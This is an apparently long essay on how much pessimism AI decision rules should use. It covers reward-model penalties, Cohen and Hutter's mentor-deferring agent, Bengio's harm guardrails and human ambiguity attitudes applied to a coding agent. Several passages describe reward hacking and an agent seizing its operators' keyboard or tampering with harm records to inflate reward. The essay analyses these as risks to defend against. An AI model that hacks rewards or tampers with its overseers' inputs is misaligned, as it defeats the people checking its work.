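On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked better than correcting it. The penalty favours familiar responses, which happened to be right more often. In one example, the reward model ranked a wordy wrong answer first of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues think this was probably because of a missing answer format, not the mistake in its arithmetic. The penalty could also reject a correct answer in an unfamiliar style.

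The error isn't a standard error either. A more elaborate second network reproduced the reward model's representations about twice as accurately but selected slightly worse answers, apparently because it also reproduced unusual responses well. The method therefore doesn't determine λ. Yu and colleagues tried weights from 0 (reward model only) to 1 (penalty only) on GSM8K. With 512 candidates, accuracy rose from 71.2% at 0 to 76.0% at 0.4 and 81.0% at 0.8, then fell to 79.8% at 1. They also prove that the penalty improves on ordinary selection in a simplified linear model, under fairly strong conditions.

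Developers can only test several pessimism settings against each other if they have a better judge than the reward model, such as an answer key. Buckman and colleagues noted that a system limited to a fixed dataset can't run such tests. Developers of language models can, because they can ask people to rate new responses, and choosing one setting takes far fewer ratings than training a reward model. But this testing can't correct for errors that the raters share with the people whose comparisons trained the reward model. Hahami and colleagues cite work that sends uncertain cases to a stronger judge instead of lowering their scores.

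### Dividing the reward by its uncertainty

In the preprint *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) divides the estimated value of an action by 1 + λ × uncertainty. The uncertainty combines disagreement among several value estimates with disagreement among three simulated annotators. The experiments use simulated robots and small grids instead of language models. In the grids, an agent can collect a misleading reward of 4 from trap squares on its way to a goal worth 10.

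On a 10 × 10 grid, the method reduced trap visits by 93.6% compared with a standard learning algorithm, from about 4,290 to 274. Average reward fell from 165.87 to 1.23. Singha says the low reward is intentional because the agent avoids the traps. But reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, so unless moves are penalized, the agent must often have failed to get there. A separate table gives 141 and 10 trap visits for a grid of the same size, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

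Dividing by an uncertainty penalty, unlike subtracting one, can make an agent prefer uncertain actions when their values are negative. Suppose two actions are both worth −4, one with no uncertainty and one for which λ × uncertainty is 1. Their scores are −4 and −2, so the agent prefers the uncertain action. Singha proves that the score falls as uncertainty rises only for actions with a positive value. Adding a constant to every reward would avoid the problem, but the size of the constant would then affect the ranking.

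The theory again does not determine λ, and Singha varies it in experiments. Singha starts from a formula that subtracts a multiple of the squared uncertainty, replaces the subtraction with a ratio to keep the result positive, and then uses the uncertainty itself instead of its square because training was more stable.

### Can early caution make later hacking worse?

Developers often train a model on a fixed set of comparisons first and against a reward model later. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, a workshop paper at the ICML machine learning conference, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that a high drift penalty in the first stage is a risky start, though it looks safe. They trained Qwen3-14B with direct preference optimization, which fits the language model to people's comparisons without a separate reward model, using drift penalties of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38 derived from percentiles of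 the training data. They then trained each version further against three smaller reward models and tracked its accuracy on GSM8K.

The measure of hacking damage divides the reward score and accuracy by their starting values, then adds up every amount by which the reward score outgrew accuracy during the second stage. Across the three penalties, the damage rose with caution, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

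This is weak evidence. If the penalty had no effect, three results would still fall in this order one time in six, although the paper reports significance at the 5% level. The measure leaves out every period in which accuracy grew more than the reward score. Most of the gaps came from such periods, and the paper wrongly treats them as signs that the reward models' scores were too high. With the lowest penalty, the gap fell as far as −3 million, probably because a starting value was close to zero. Sahoo and colleagues also raised the second-stage drift penalty along with the first-stage penalty, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of early caution.

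Their explanation is that a high penalty makes the model's responses less varied, so training exploits the reward models' errors faster. But the responses were almost equally varied in all three versions, and the proof in their appendix shows that variety increases with the penalty.

The paper proposes 1.08 as the best drift penalty. This value comes from fitting a curve with three free parameters to the three results and taking the point where damage reaches 1.5 times its value at the lowest penalty. The paper doesn't explain the choice of 1.5. By its own measure, the lowest penalty is the best of the three, so 1.08 is at most an upper limit. Its definition of the best penalty also includes the quality of the first stage's training, but the calculation leaves that out. A more modest version of the paper's concern is still reasonable. Staying close to a reference model in one stage doesn't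 guarantee that the next stage's reward model will be accurate there.

### When the minimum cannot choose

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, also a preprint, study best-of-N selection mathematically, treating every response as either good (1) or bad (0). The system has a set of possible reward functions that includes the true one, and a record of which sampled responses were good. It keeps the functions that fit the record and rate at least one new candidate as good. A pessimistic system then scores each candidate at its minimum over those functions, so it approves a response only if all of them rate it as good.

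Pessimism sometimes works perfectly. Suppose a company accepts rewrites up to a size limit that differs between programs and that the coding agent doesn't know. If at least one candidate is acceptable, the smallest must be, and the pessimistic rule chooses it. Hanneke and colleagues show that a system that learns a single good-or-bad reward function before looking at the candidates can do no better than guessing here.

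In another case, every prompt has two possible responses, A and B. On all but one prompt, A is good and B may or may not be. On the remaining prompt, B is good and A may or may not be, but the system doesn't know which prompt this is. When it sees a new prompt, it can't rule out that this is the exception. Some reward functions therefore rate only A as good and others rate only B as good, so both responses have a minimum reward of 0 and the pessimistic rule gives no basis for choosing between them. A system that always picked A would be wrong on at most one prompt.

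Hanneke and colleagues' method has no pessimism parameter. The system learns from the record to tell which response is good in a pair where the other is bad. It then compares every pair of candidates and picks the one with the most wins. If it judges every good-bad pair correctly, each good response beats all the bad ones, so the winner is good. If the model gives a good response at least 20% of the time and the developer accepts a 5% failure rate, the theorem requires 19 candidates. The training data required grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates.

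Researchers have proved that some method can learn to choose well if and only if there is a limit on the number of pairs of options for which the set of reward functions allows every combination of winners. The result assumes that the set contains the true reward function, and it covers only binary rewards (good or bad).

The second case is a problem only for complete pessimism. A and B have the same minimum, so the mixture of expected value and minimum ranks them by expected value whenever ε is below 1. It therefore picks A as long as the system assigns a low probability to any given prompt being the exception.

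## Can a safety guarantee fix the degree of pessimism?

A designer who has no better judge to test settings against could decide how often a disaster is tolerable and find the degree of pessimism that keeps to that rate. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent with one pessimism parameter, β, and proves how close to 1 β has to be for the agent to avoid causing something that has never happened before.

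### How the agent chooses

The agent has a possibly infinite list of world-models. Each predicts what the agent will observe and what reward between 0 and 1 it will receive after any sequence of actions. The agent gives each model a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

At every step, the agent adds models to a set in order of their current weight, highest first, until their combined weight exceeds β. A plan's pessimistic value is its lowest expected reward under any model in the set, and the agent prefers the plan with the highest pessimistic value. This rule is maximin over a set that grows with β.

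If we treat the coding agent's three hypotheses as its models, a β below 0.9 leaves out H3 and the agent chooses Bold. At 0.9 or above, the set includes H3 and the agent chooses Safe. No β makes it choose Middle. As with ordered weighted averaging, splitting a hypothesis can change the choice. If the designer split H1 into seven equally likely versions, H3 would rank above each of them, and the agent would choose Safe even with β at 0.5.

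A pessimistic agent avoids trying new things, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a human expert, who can act in its place. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their current weights, and calculates the reward the mentor would get if both were correct. It defers if this reward exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is zero.

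Suppose we rescale the coding agent's values so that −20 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, and the agent is sure the company's engineers would pick the best action under whichever hypothesis is true. With β at 0.9, Safe has a pessimistic value of 0.73. The engineers' action would be worth 0.27 more than that under H1, 0.13 more under H2 and the same under H3. If the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, as in one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the agent asks the engineers 10% of the time and otherwise chooses Safe.

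### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and its chance of deferring falls to zero. If the mentor could do much better, the agent would keep deferring now and then, and would see enough of the mentor's behaviour for its top models to agree on how much reward that behaviour earns. It would then pick a plan at least as good.

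The proof assumes that the agent's lists include the true environment and the mentor's policy, and it does not bound how long the agent takes to catch up. Cohen and Hutter point out that nobody can bound the losses along the way in environments this general, because they may contain traps from which no agent can recover.

### The guarantee

The main theorem concerns events. An event is anything that a history of actions and observations, together with the latest action, either does or doesn't satisfy, such as "the agent has just deleted the customers' records". Suppose the event has never happened. The theorem gives a lower limit on the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time:

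1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior weight of the true world-model, and c is the ratio of a twin model's prior weight to w. The twin makes the same predictions as the true model until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. This c is unrelated to the confidence width.

Until the event happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no evidence can change the ratio of their weights from c. If the twin's current weight is above 1 − β, the agent's set must include it, because the excluded models have a combined weight below 1 − β. Any plan that starts by causing the event then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent prefers any plan with a positive value and defers to the mentor if there is none.

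It remains to show that the twin's weight stays high enough. On average, the inverse of the true model's weight never rises as evidence comes in, like the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. The chance that it ever rises k-fold is at most 1/k, since otherwise buying such a share at the start and selling after a k-fold rise would make money on average. So the true model's weight falls to w/k or below with probability at most 1/k. Setting k to c × w / (1 − β) gives the theorem.

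### From a failure rate to β

Rearranging the formula gives the β that a tolerated failure rate requires:

β = 1 − failure rate × c × w

Suppose w is 0.01 and c is 0.1.

| β | Guaranteed probability that the agent does not cause the event |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | no guarantee |
| 0.999 | no guarantee |
| 0.9999 | 90% |
| 0.99999 | 99% |

So a tolerated failure rate determines β only if the designer knows c and w. A prior weight of 0.01 is also optimistic. If the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its description, as is common for very large sets of models, a model with a 100-bit description has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰.

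Cohen and Hutter suggest raising w by letting the mentor act for a while and using the resulting weights as the new prior. This could make w large, since wrong models lose weight as data come in. But the mentor's data can't raise c, because a mentor who avoids the event produces no data that distinguish the twin from the truth. If the event takes 20 bits to describe, c is about one in a million under the same kind of prior. Even with w close to 1, a 99% guarantee would need a β of about 0.99999999.

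The size of c is harder to estimate. The theorem is attractive because it covers disasters that nobody can define formally. In an essay that introduces the paper and shares its title, Cohen writes that the designer needs only an upper bound on the computational complexity of the bad outcome. That bound ensures that the twin is on the agent's list, but it doesn't determine the twin's weight, which β depends on. Cohen accepts that less simple events need a higher β. A designer who can't describe the event therefore can't calculate the β that would prevent it.

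But a small c for complicated events also allows the agent to act at all. Every action makes something happen for the first time, even if it is as trivial as a forty-first bug fix. The agent ignores most of these new events because it gives very little weight to the models in which they end all reward.

### Who takes the last step

The theorem shows only that the agent will not cause the event with its next action. One can define a wider event, "the agent takes an action that will probably lead to the disaster later", but Cohen notes that this event may be too complex for the agent's models to detect.

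The wording leaves out the choices that lead up to an event, as another of Cohen and Hutter's examples shows. A mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads pays 1 while tails pays 0.5. They prove that an agent with β near 1 doesn't become indistinguishable from its mentor. At any β below 1, the agent learns to pick heads noticeably more than half the time, and an outside observer eventually becomes 99% sure that the choices are biased. But the theorem also applies to the event of the observer becoming sure. With β close enough to 1, the agent will therefore probably leave the choice that finally convinces the observer to the mentor, after making most of the earlier choices itself.

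The protection against an event also ends the first time the event happens. If an engineer deletes the customers' records even once during a test and the agent keeps receiving rewards, the twin no longer fits the data and the theorem no longer applies to deletions.

A sufficiently pessimistic agent won't cause an unprecedented event on its own, whether it would be beneficial or disastrous. A comment on Cohen's essay calls the agent an interesting sort of conservative that won't take extreme action even in extreme circumstances. For example, if attackers broke into the company's systems and the only remedy was to shut down a service that had never been shut down before, the agent would have to leave the decision to its mentor.

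### Whether a safe setting is a useful one

Cohen and Hutter argue informally that the agent could still outperform people. They suggest, hesitantly, that humans very often fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what they have seen, and that a 99% pessimistic agent should exploit them. But this argument for usefulness relies on a different value of β from the argument for safety. With w at 0.01 and c at 0.1, a β of 0.99 carries no guarantee, and at 0.99999 the agent could count only on patterns that are 99.999% likely to be real.

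Cohen concedes in the essay that it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a β that inspired confidence in its safety, and that it might never become particularly superhuman. It would also need more observations before acting on its own.

Nobody can run the agent as defined, except with very simple sets of models. Cohen warns that practical approximations might lose the safety results. He imagines one in which an adversary takes the agent's plan and searches for a simple world-model that fits the past but in which the plan would turn out badly. This resembles the adversary in the multiplier rule, except that a preference for simple models, rather than θ, would limit which models the adversary can choose.

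### When the models disagree about reward

Cohen and Hutter treat the case closest to uncertainty about objectives only informally. Suppose an agent's operators type its rewards into a computer. Under one model, reward measures how satisfied the operators are. Under another, reward is whatever someone types at that keyboard. Both models fit all the data so far, but if the agent seizes the keyboard, the first predicts low reward and the second predicts high reward.

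Suppose the keyboard model has a weight of 0.9 and the satisfaction model 0.1. Seizing the keyboard is worth 1 under the keyboard model and 0 under the satisfaction model, while honest work is worth 0.8 under both. An agent that maximizes expected value should seize the keyboard, because the expected value of doing so is 0.9 and that of honest work is 0.8. If β is 0.9 or above, the set includes the satisfaction model, so seizing the keyboard has a pessimistic value of 0 and the agent works honestly.

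Cohen thinks that avoiding this kind of tampering requires a much lower β than the theorem requires for avoiding catastrophes in general. That is plausible if the satisfaction model has substantial weight. But its weight relative to the keyboard model comes from the prior, because honest work gives no evidence for one over the other. Cohen and Hutter don't claim to have settled the matter, and say that reassuring arguments deserve more scrutiny than worrying ones.

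### Bounding the probability of harm

Later work applies the same mathematics to a guardrail, a separate check that can block an agent's proposed actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a set of theories, each of which predicts the probability that an action causes harm. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fixed share, the cut-off, of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It blocks an action if any kept theory predicts a probability of harm above a chosen limit.

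Suppose Bold has a 50% chance of driving customers away under H3 and a 1% chance under H1 and H2. The average probability of harm, weighted by credence, is 5.9%, so a guardrail that limits this average to 10% allows Bold. A guardrail with a cut-off of 0.1 or less keeps H3 and blocks Bold.

Suppose the cut-off is below the tolerated failure rate multiplied by the prior weight of the true theory. Then, with probability at least one minus that rate, the highest harm estimate among the theories kept is at least as high as the true probability of harm at every step. The condition does not include c, because each theory already predicts harm. But the designer needs a source of data about harm, which the paper leaves to future work.

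The experiment shows how much reward an agent gives up to get the guarantee. In each round, the agent picked one of ten options whose average rewards depended on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, and an episode ended in an "explosion" if a reward was too high. With 1,024 equally likely lists, guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 5% requires a cut-off below about 0.00005. Over 10,000 episodes, guardrails with a cut-off near zero rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded and earned little. With a cut-off near 1, it exploded often. Intermediate cut-offs performed roughly like the plain average, and sometimes led to both more explosions and less reward.

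Even a guardrail that used the true theory let many agents explode when the limit was 10% per action, because taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A designer therefore has to account for the number of actions when setting the limit, which is a separate choice from the cut-off.

Bengio and colleagues also cover tampering. They compare a theory about whether harm has occurred with one about whether somebody has recorded it. The two agree as long as the records are accurate, so a low enough cut-off keeps both, and the system can avoid a first act of tampering if the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harm. Once a record is wrong, the data favour the theory about records. The paper's open problems include limiting excessive caution and stopping the agent from finding loopholes in the harm estimates.

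*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more recent design that no longer takes the worst plausible theory. The system is trained to estimate posterior probabilities without any reward for the effects of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if the system's estimate of the log-odds of harm exceeds the log-odds of harm from withholding it by more than a threshold. If withholding has a 1% risk, Bold's 5.9% is 1.8 higher on the log-odds scale, so a threshold of 2 would allow the rewrite and a threshold of 1.5 would block it.

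The theory takes the acceptable level of harm as given. Its safety result is relative to the posterior and does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data. If the coding agent gives H3 a credence of 10% only because it lacks better evidence, a perfectly honest system will still report 10%. Worst-case rules were meant to guard against errors in credences like this one.

### Deferring without a prior

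Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that Bayesian methods need a prior that includes the true world-model, or something close to it, and a posterior that is feasible to compute. A short list of possible environments satisfies both conditions but is unrealistic in many settings. Their own method still relies on a mentor but does not need a prior.

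In their model, the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximize the product of the payoffs. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. A small average risk is therefore not enough, and the agent's total shortfall from the mentor has to shrink towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same model and also considers the sum of the shortfalls, which can represent the total irreversible damage.

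The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only by asking a mentor. Plaut and colleagues assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, so the agent can rely on distances between situations instead of probabilities. But they prove that in general, however safe the mentor is, any method must either keep asking at a constant rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in settings where catastrophes cannot happen, the shortfall and the rate of asking under their method both approach zero over time.

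The guarantee contains no β or prior weight. Instead, the designer has to decide which mentor is safe enough to copy and assume that similar situations call for similar actions. For the coding agent, that assumption is doubtful when two programs look alike but only one has customers who depend on its old behaviour.

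## Should an AI copy measured human attitudes to ambiguity?

Plaut and colleagues' agent copies what a trusted mentor does. A designer could instead set α to match people's measured attitude to unknown odds. Economists have measured this attitude in thousands of people, so α, unlike most numbers in a cautious rule, need not come from the designer's judgment alone.

### Matching probabilities

Suppose you can win €15 by drawing a purple ball from either of two urns, each holding 100 purple and yellow balls. One has 50 of each colour, and the other has an unknown mixture. If you choose the known urn, the experimenter reduces its purple balls to 25 and asks again, adjusting the number until you are indifferent. If that happens at 40 purple balls, your matching probability for the unknown urn is 40%. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2016), in *Ambiguity Attitudes in a Large Representative Sample*,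 prove that under many theories of choice this probability reflects only your attitude to ambiguity, because your feelings about money and known risks affect both bets equally.

Urns make it easy to separate attitude from belief, because nobody has a reason to expect more purple balls than yellow ones. Outside the laboratory it is harder. Someone who values a bet on rising share prices like a 40% chance may dislike unknown odds, or may simply expect prices to fall. Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, get round this by dividing the future into three events, exactly one of which must happen, and finding a match for each event and for each pair of events. An early version of the paper, Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2016), defines two indices:

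b = 1 − average match for one event − average match for two events

a = 1 − 3 × (average match for two events − average match for one event)

If you treat unknown odds like known ones, your three single matches add up to 1 and your three pair matches add up to 2. The averages are 1/3 and 2/3, so both indices are zero whatever you believe about each event. A positive b means your matches are too low overall, which is ambiguity aversion. A positive a means your matches rise too little as events become more likely. Baillon and colleagues call this insensitivity, and the index reaches 1 when you make no distinction between single events and pairs.

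Von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2022), in *The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes*, applied the method to 2,177 Dutch adults in six waves between 2018 and 2021. The respondents could win €20 on the Amsterdam stock index, and the events were a rise of more than 10% over six months, a fall of more than 5%, and anything in between. The average matches were 35%, 37% and 56% for the single events and 51%, 55% and 42% for their opposites. These give b = 0.08 and a = 0.80. On average, the respondents would have given up about 8% of a small prize to avoid the ambiguity, and their matches rose only a fifth as much as their beliefs implied.

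### From a match to α

Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2021), in *Belief hedges*, derive the link to alpha-maxmin:

b = (2α − 1) × average gap between the highest and lowest probability of an event in the set of priors

Someone whose match is 40% for purple and 40% for yellow has a b of 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. If she considers every mixture, the gap is 1, so 2α − 1 is 0.2 and α is 0.6. If she considers only mixtures from 30% to 70% purple, the gap is 0.4, so 2α − 1 is 0.5 and α is 0.75. This fits her match, since three quarters of the weight on 30% and one quarter on 70% gives 40%. If she considers only 40% to 60%, α is 1.

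So a single answer to one question is consistent with any α from 0.6 to 1. If the designer copies α into the coding agent but allows every prior, the agent chooses Middle when α is 0.6 and Safe when α is 0.75.

The second index narrows this down if the designer is willing to assume a shape for the set. Suppose the set contains every prior that puts a share 1 − a of its probability on the person's central credences and the remaining share a anywhere at all. *Belief hedges* shows that this a is the insensitivity index, so

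α = 1/2 + b / (2a)

The assumed shape matters, because other pairs of set and weight can produce the same answers.

### What people choose

Dimmock and colleagues asked three questions of 666 adults from a representative Dutch panel, who could each win a real prize of €15. One question was about the urns with two colours. The other two were about urns with ten colours, of which one colour won in one question and nine won in the other.

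| Winning colours | Share that first chose the known urn | Share that first chose the unknown urn | Average match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 33.5% | 49.4% | 22% |
| 1 of 2 | 68.3% | 22.1% | 40% |
| 9 of 10 | 53.2% | 35.3% | 69% |

When only one colour in ten would win, more people preferred the unknown urn, as Ellsberg had predicted in 1962. The average indices were 0.12 for aversion and 0.41 for insensitivity, which gives an α of about 0.65. After allowing for random mistakes in people's answers, von Gaudecker and colleagues estimate average aversion at about 0.07 and insensitivity at 0.58, which gives an α of about 0.56. Their insensitivity estimate is well below the 0.80 that the simple formula gives for the average matches, so the results also depend on the estimation method.

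Experiments commonly find the reversal for unlikely gains. *Ambiguity attitudes* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015) surveys these experiments, and Baillon and colleagues summarize its pattern as strong aversion to ambiguity when gains are nearly certain, a good deal of neutrality when they are moderately likely, and a preference for ambiguity when they are unlikely.

*Belief hedges* reports that the pattern reverses for losses. People tend to prefer unknown odds when a loss is likely and avoid them when it is unlikely. Overall, they seek ambiguity about losses more often than they avoid it.

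L'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018), in *Off the charts*, found little sign that people seek ambiguity, even for losses or small probabilities. They ran the same experiment with 2,939 students in 30 countries, asking how much certain money was as good as a bet on an urn of eight numbered balls. The students could see the numbers in one urn but not in the other. For bets involving losses, they started with enough money to cover the largest possible loss. Students disliked ambiguity about gains in every country, but disliked it much less for losses. The researchers calculated each person's attitude by subtracting one valuation from another, and they acknowledge that the errors in the two may accumulate. They also report that Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve found low ambiguity aversion in general in 2012, so even the dislike of the unknown urn may be weaker than Ellsberg's examples suggest.

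To apply these findings to Bold, a designer has to decide whether −20 under H3 is a loss. If so, it is an unlikely one, which people tend to treat cautiously. But it is a loss only because of where zero is set in the table. If the designer adds 20 to every value, which changes no comparison under expected value, Bold is worth 0 under H3 and has a 90% chance of a large gain. People's caution about likely gains then applies instead, and it differs in strength from their caution about unlikely losses.

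H3 might also be much less likely than 10%. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming in on ambiguity attitudes*, found that people overweight very unlikely events, and give such an event more weight on its own than as part of a larger event. The paper warns against extrapolating to very unlikely events from experiments on moderately likely ones, yet the hypotheses that make expected value and maximin disagree are often very unlikely.

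### How much people differ

People vary widely around the averages. In the sample of Dimmock and colleagues, the standard deviation of b was 0.41, more than three times its mean. Age, income, education, risk aversion and the other background variables together explained at most 5.4% of the variation in any of their measures. L'Haridon and colleagues explained much of the difference between countries with a few economic statistics, but their best model explained only 3% of the variation between individuals.

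Von Gaudecker and colleagues sort their respondents into four groups, each with 20% to 30% of the sample. One group behaves much like expected-value maximizers. Two are very insensitive to likelihood, one of which dislikes ambiguity while the other slightly likes it. The last group's answers are too noisy to reveal much about their attitudes. An α of 0.56 averages over all four groups and doesn't describe any of them well.

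Attitudes are more stable than this suggests. Once von Gaudecker and colleagues correct for measurement error, a person's estimates in one wave are the best predictor of their estimates in another. Aversion to ambiguity about the stock market also carries over to bets on winter temperatures. *Ambiguity Attitudes about Investments* reports that investors' aversion is highly correlated across a familiar share, two stock indices and a cryptocurrency. Insensitivity carries over less well in the Dutch data. That makes sense if insensitivity partly reflects how much ambiguity people perceive, since someone may trust their judgment about shares but not about the weather.

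So the objection that attitudes change from one setting to the next holds for a more than for b. Unfortunately α depends on both.

### Giving the agent the average attitude

Measured attitudes to ambiguity do relate to real decisions. Von Gaudecker and colleagues found that the group close to expected value held the most in risky assets and the group averse to ambiguity held the least, even after they controlled for wealth and risk aversion. This supports the main argument for copying these attitudes, which is that the agent acts for somebody. If the company would pay to avoid unknown odds, a designer needs a reason to build an agent that wouldn't.

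If the designer gives the coding agent the average attitude of the 666 Dutch adults (a = 0.41, α about 0.65), each option's score is 59% of its expected value plus 26.5% of its worst value plus 14.5% of its best. Bold scores −0.43, Middle 3.88 and Safe 2, so the agent chooses Middle, which seems sensible.

But this caution comes almost entirely from people's insensitivity, not their aversion. With a at 0.41, the set of priors includes credences in H3 as high as 47%, so the agent chooses Middle for any α above about 0.21. If a were below about 0.06, the agent would choose Bold.

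Baillon and colleagues found that time pressure increased people's insensitivity but not their aversion, which is evidence that insensitivity comes from limits on people's thinking. A designer who copies the insensitivity parameter *a* is therefore at least partly copying how people reason when they find a question hard.

Insensitivity also makes the agent overvalue long shots. The earlier test of alpha-maxmin used a one-in-a-thousand hypothesis under which Bold is worth 100. If the agent has the average human attitude, that hypothesis raises Bold's score from −0.43 to about 12.7, and the agent rewrites the whole program.

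The designer could leave out insensitivity, taking only α from people and the set of priors from the agent's own evidence. With the narrow set, where the credence in H3 runs from 0.05 to 0.2, the agent switches from Bold to Middle at an α of about 0.54. It would choose Middle with either Dutch average, 0.65 or 0.56, though at 0.56 Middle leads by only 4.91 to 4.83. More than a quarter of the estimates by von Gaudecker and colleagues have negative aversion, meaning an α below one half, and an agent copying any of those would choose Bold. If a company's α is near the middle of the range of estimates, measurement error could determine whether the agent rewrites everything.

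### Copying a mistake

If people's attitude to ambiguity is partly a mistake, the company might not want the agent to share it. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether a careful person can dislike ambiguity at all, but some of the evidence is of people making plain errors.

One suspected error is in combining probabilities. Suppose a coin decides whether the unknown urn is 30% or 70% purple. The chance of drawing purple is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 50%, so the bet is as good as one on the known urn, but many people value such two-stage lotteries differently from a simple 50% chance. In 2007 the economist Yoram Halevy found that the people who made this error tended to be the ones who showed ambiguity aversion by avoiding the unknown urn. If people treat every unknown urn as a two-stage lottery and then misjudge it, they would presumably want an agent to combine the probabilities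 correctly.

It is less clear whether the first error, aversion to two-stage lotteries, causes the second, aversion to ambiguity. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which an intervention designed to reduce the first had no effect on the second. That suggests the two are psychologically separate, even if the same people often show both.

People also contradict themselves. Dimmock and colleagues asked each person two further questions, with the known urn made 20% better or 20% worse than their own match. When it was better, 19.7% still chose the unknown urn, and when it was worse, 34.1% still chose the known one. The true rates are probably lower, because a programming error made the two urns closer in value than intended in roughly a third of these questions. In the stock market study, 55% of people in a typical wave gave at least one event a higher match than a broader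 event that included it, which no theory of attitudes can justify. Averaging reduces random errors of this kind, but not errors that most people make in the same direction.

### Language models as subjects

The few studies so far offer little evidence that language models pick up human attitudes to ambiguity from the human writing they are trained on. If they did, a designer might be able to rely on a model instead of measuring those attitudes.

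*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered small open models, including Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, a choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and one with 50 balls in an unknown mixture. Most of the models chose the known urn nearly every time, which the paper describes as far stronger aversion than people typically show. In the Dutch sample, about two thirds of people chose it. But choosing the known urn at even odds shows only that the match is below 50%. A model with a match of 49% and one with a match of 10% would both choose it every time, so the result gives little information about the size of b and none about α.

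The attitude was also easy to shift. Qwen3-4B and the version of Olmo3-7B that reasons before answering moved towards neutrality when the researchers used one of their two methods to induce sadness. The company is unlikely to want the agent's caution to depend on the emotional tone of a prompt.

Richer experiments have trouble separating attitude from belief. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* reports a study in which OpenAI's GPT-4o judged 30 gambles on urns of 60 to 120 balls, with prizes from $0 to $3 and three levels of ambiguity. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) explains why a study of this kind can't establish ambiguity aversion if it fits a model of expected utility with random error. An AI model that avoids ambiguous urns might dislike ambiguity, expect bad draws, or answer partly at random, and the fitted equations can't distinguish these explanations.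 The paper recommends adding an explicit parameter for ambiguity, such as the α in alpha-maxmin. Finding the matches for three events and their pairs, as Baillon and colleagues do, would also control for beliefs.

Other studies, of known risks or older systems, don't suggest that models share a single attitude either. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models with a matched group of people. Models trained to reason came close to maximizing expected payoffs, while conversational models were slightly more like people and responded to the order and wording of the options. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), some models were more risk-averse than people and others less. People raised their bets as the odds improved, while the models mostly stuck to a fixed strategy. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), which tested models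 such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, found that more advanced models gave more rational answers to questions about probabilities but less rational ones to questions about preferences.

A company that builds its coding agent on a language model may therefore get an attitude to ambiguity that nobody chose, and that attitude may change with a newer version of the model.

### Stakes, and who bears the loss

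People in these experiments played for €15 or €20, which was enough to change their answers. In the Dutch panel, average aversion was 0.12 with real prizes and 0.07 with imaginary ones, and answers about imaginary prizes hardly predicted anyone's financial decisions. But a rewrite that drives away customers puts something different at stake. Under the multiplier rule, caution grows with the stakes, while under alpha-maxmin the same α applies to €15 and to a company's survival. The small-stakes data can't show which rule describes people better when a lot is at risk.

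A company could measure its own attitude instead of borrowing a national average. It might ask its managers to bet on which of three ranges the number of customer complaints will fall in after a rewrite, and calculate b and a from their matches. This works because the company can count the complaints and pay the winners. It couldn't settle a bet on which of H1, H2 or H3 is true, since its own managers may not agree. The agent would therefore have to apply an attitude measured on complaints to a question about values, and von Gaudecker and colleagues found insensitivity least reliable at that step.

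The managers would also be betting their own money, whereas under H3 the customers bear much of the loss. L'Haridon and colleagues promised their students anonymity partly because people may become more averse to ambiguity when others can scrutinize their choices. A manager who has to explain a failed rewrite to customers faces that scrutiny, as does anyone who has to explain what the agent did. The attitude that matters for the agent may be the one people have when they answer to somebody else, which a private bet on an urn doesn't measure.
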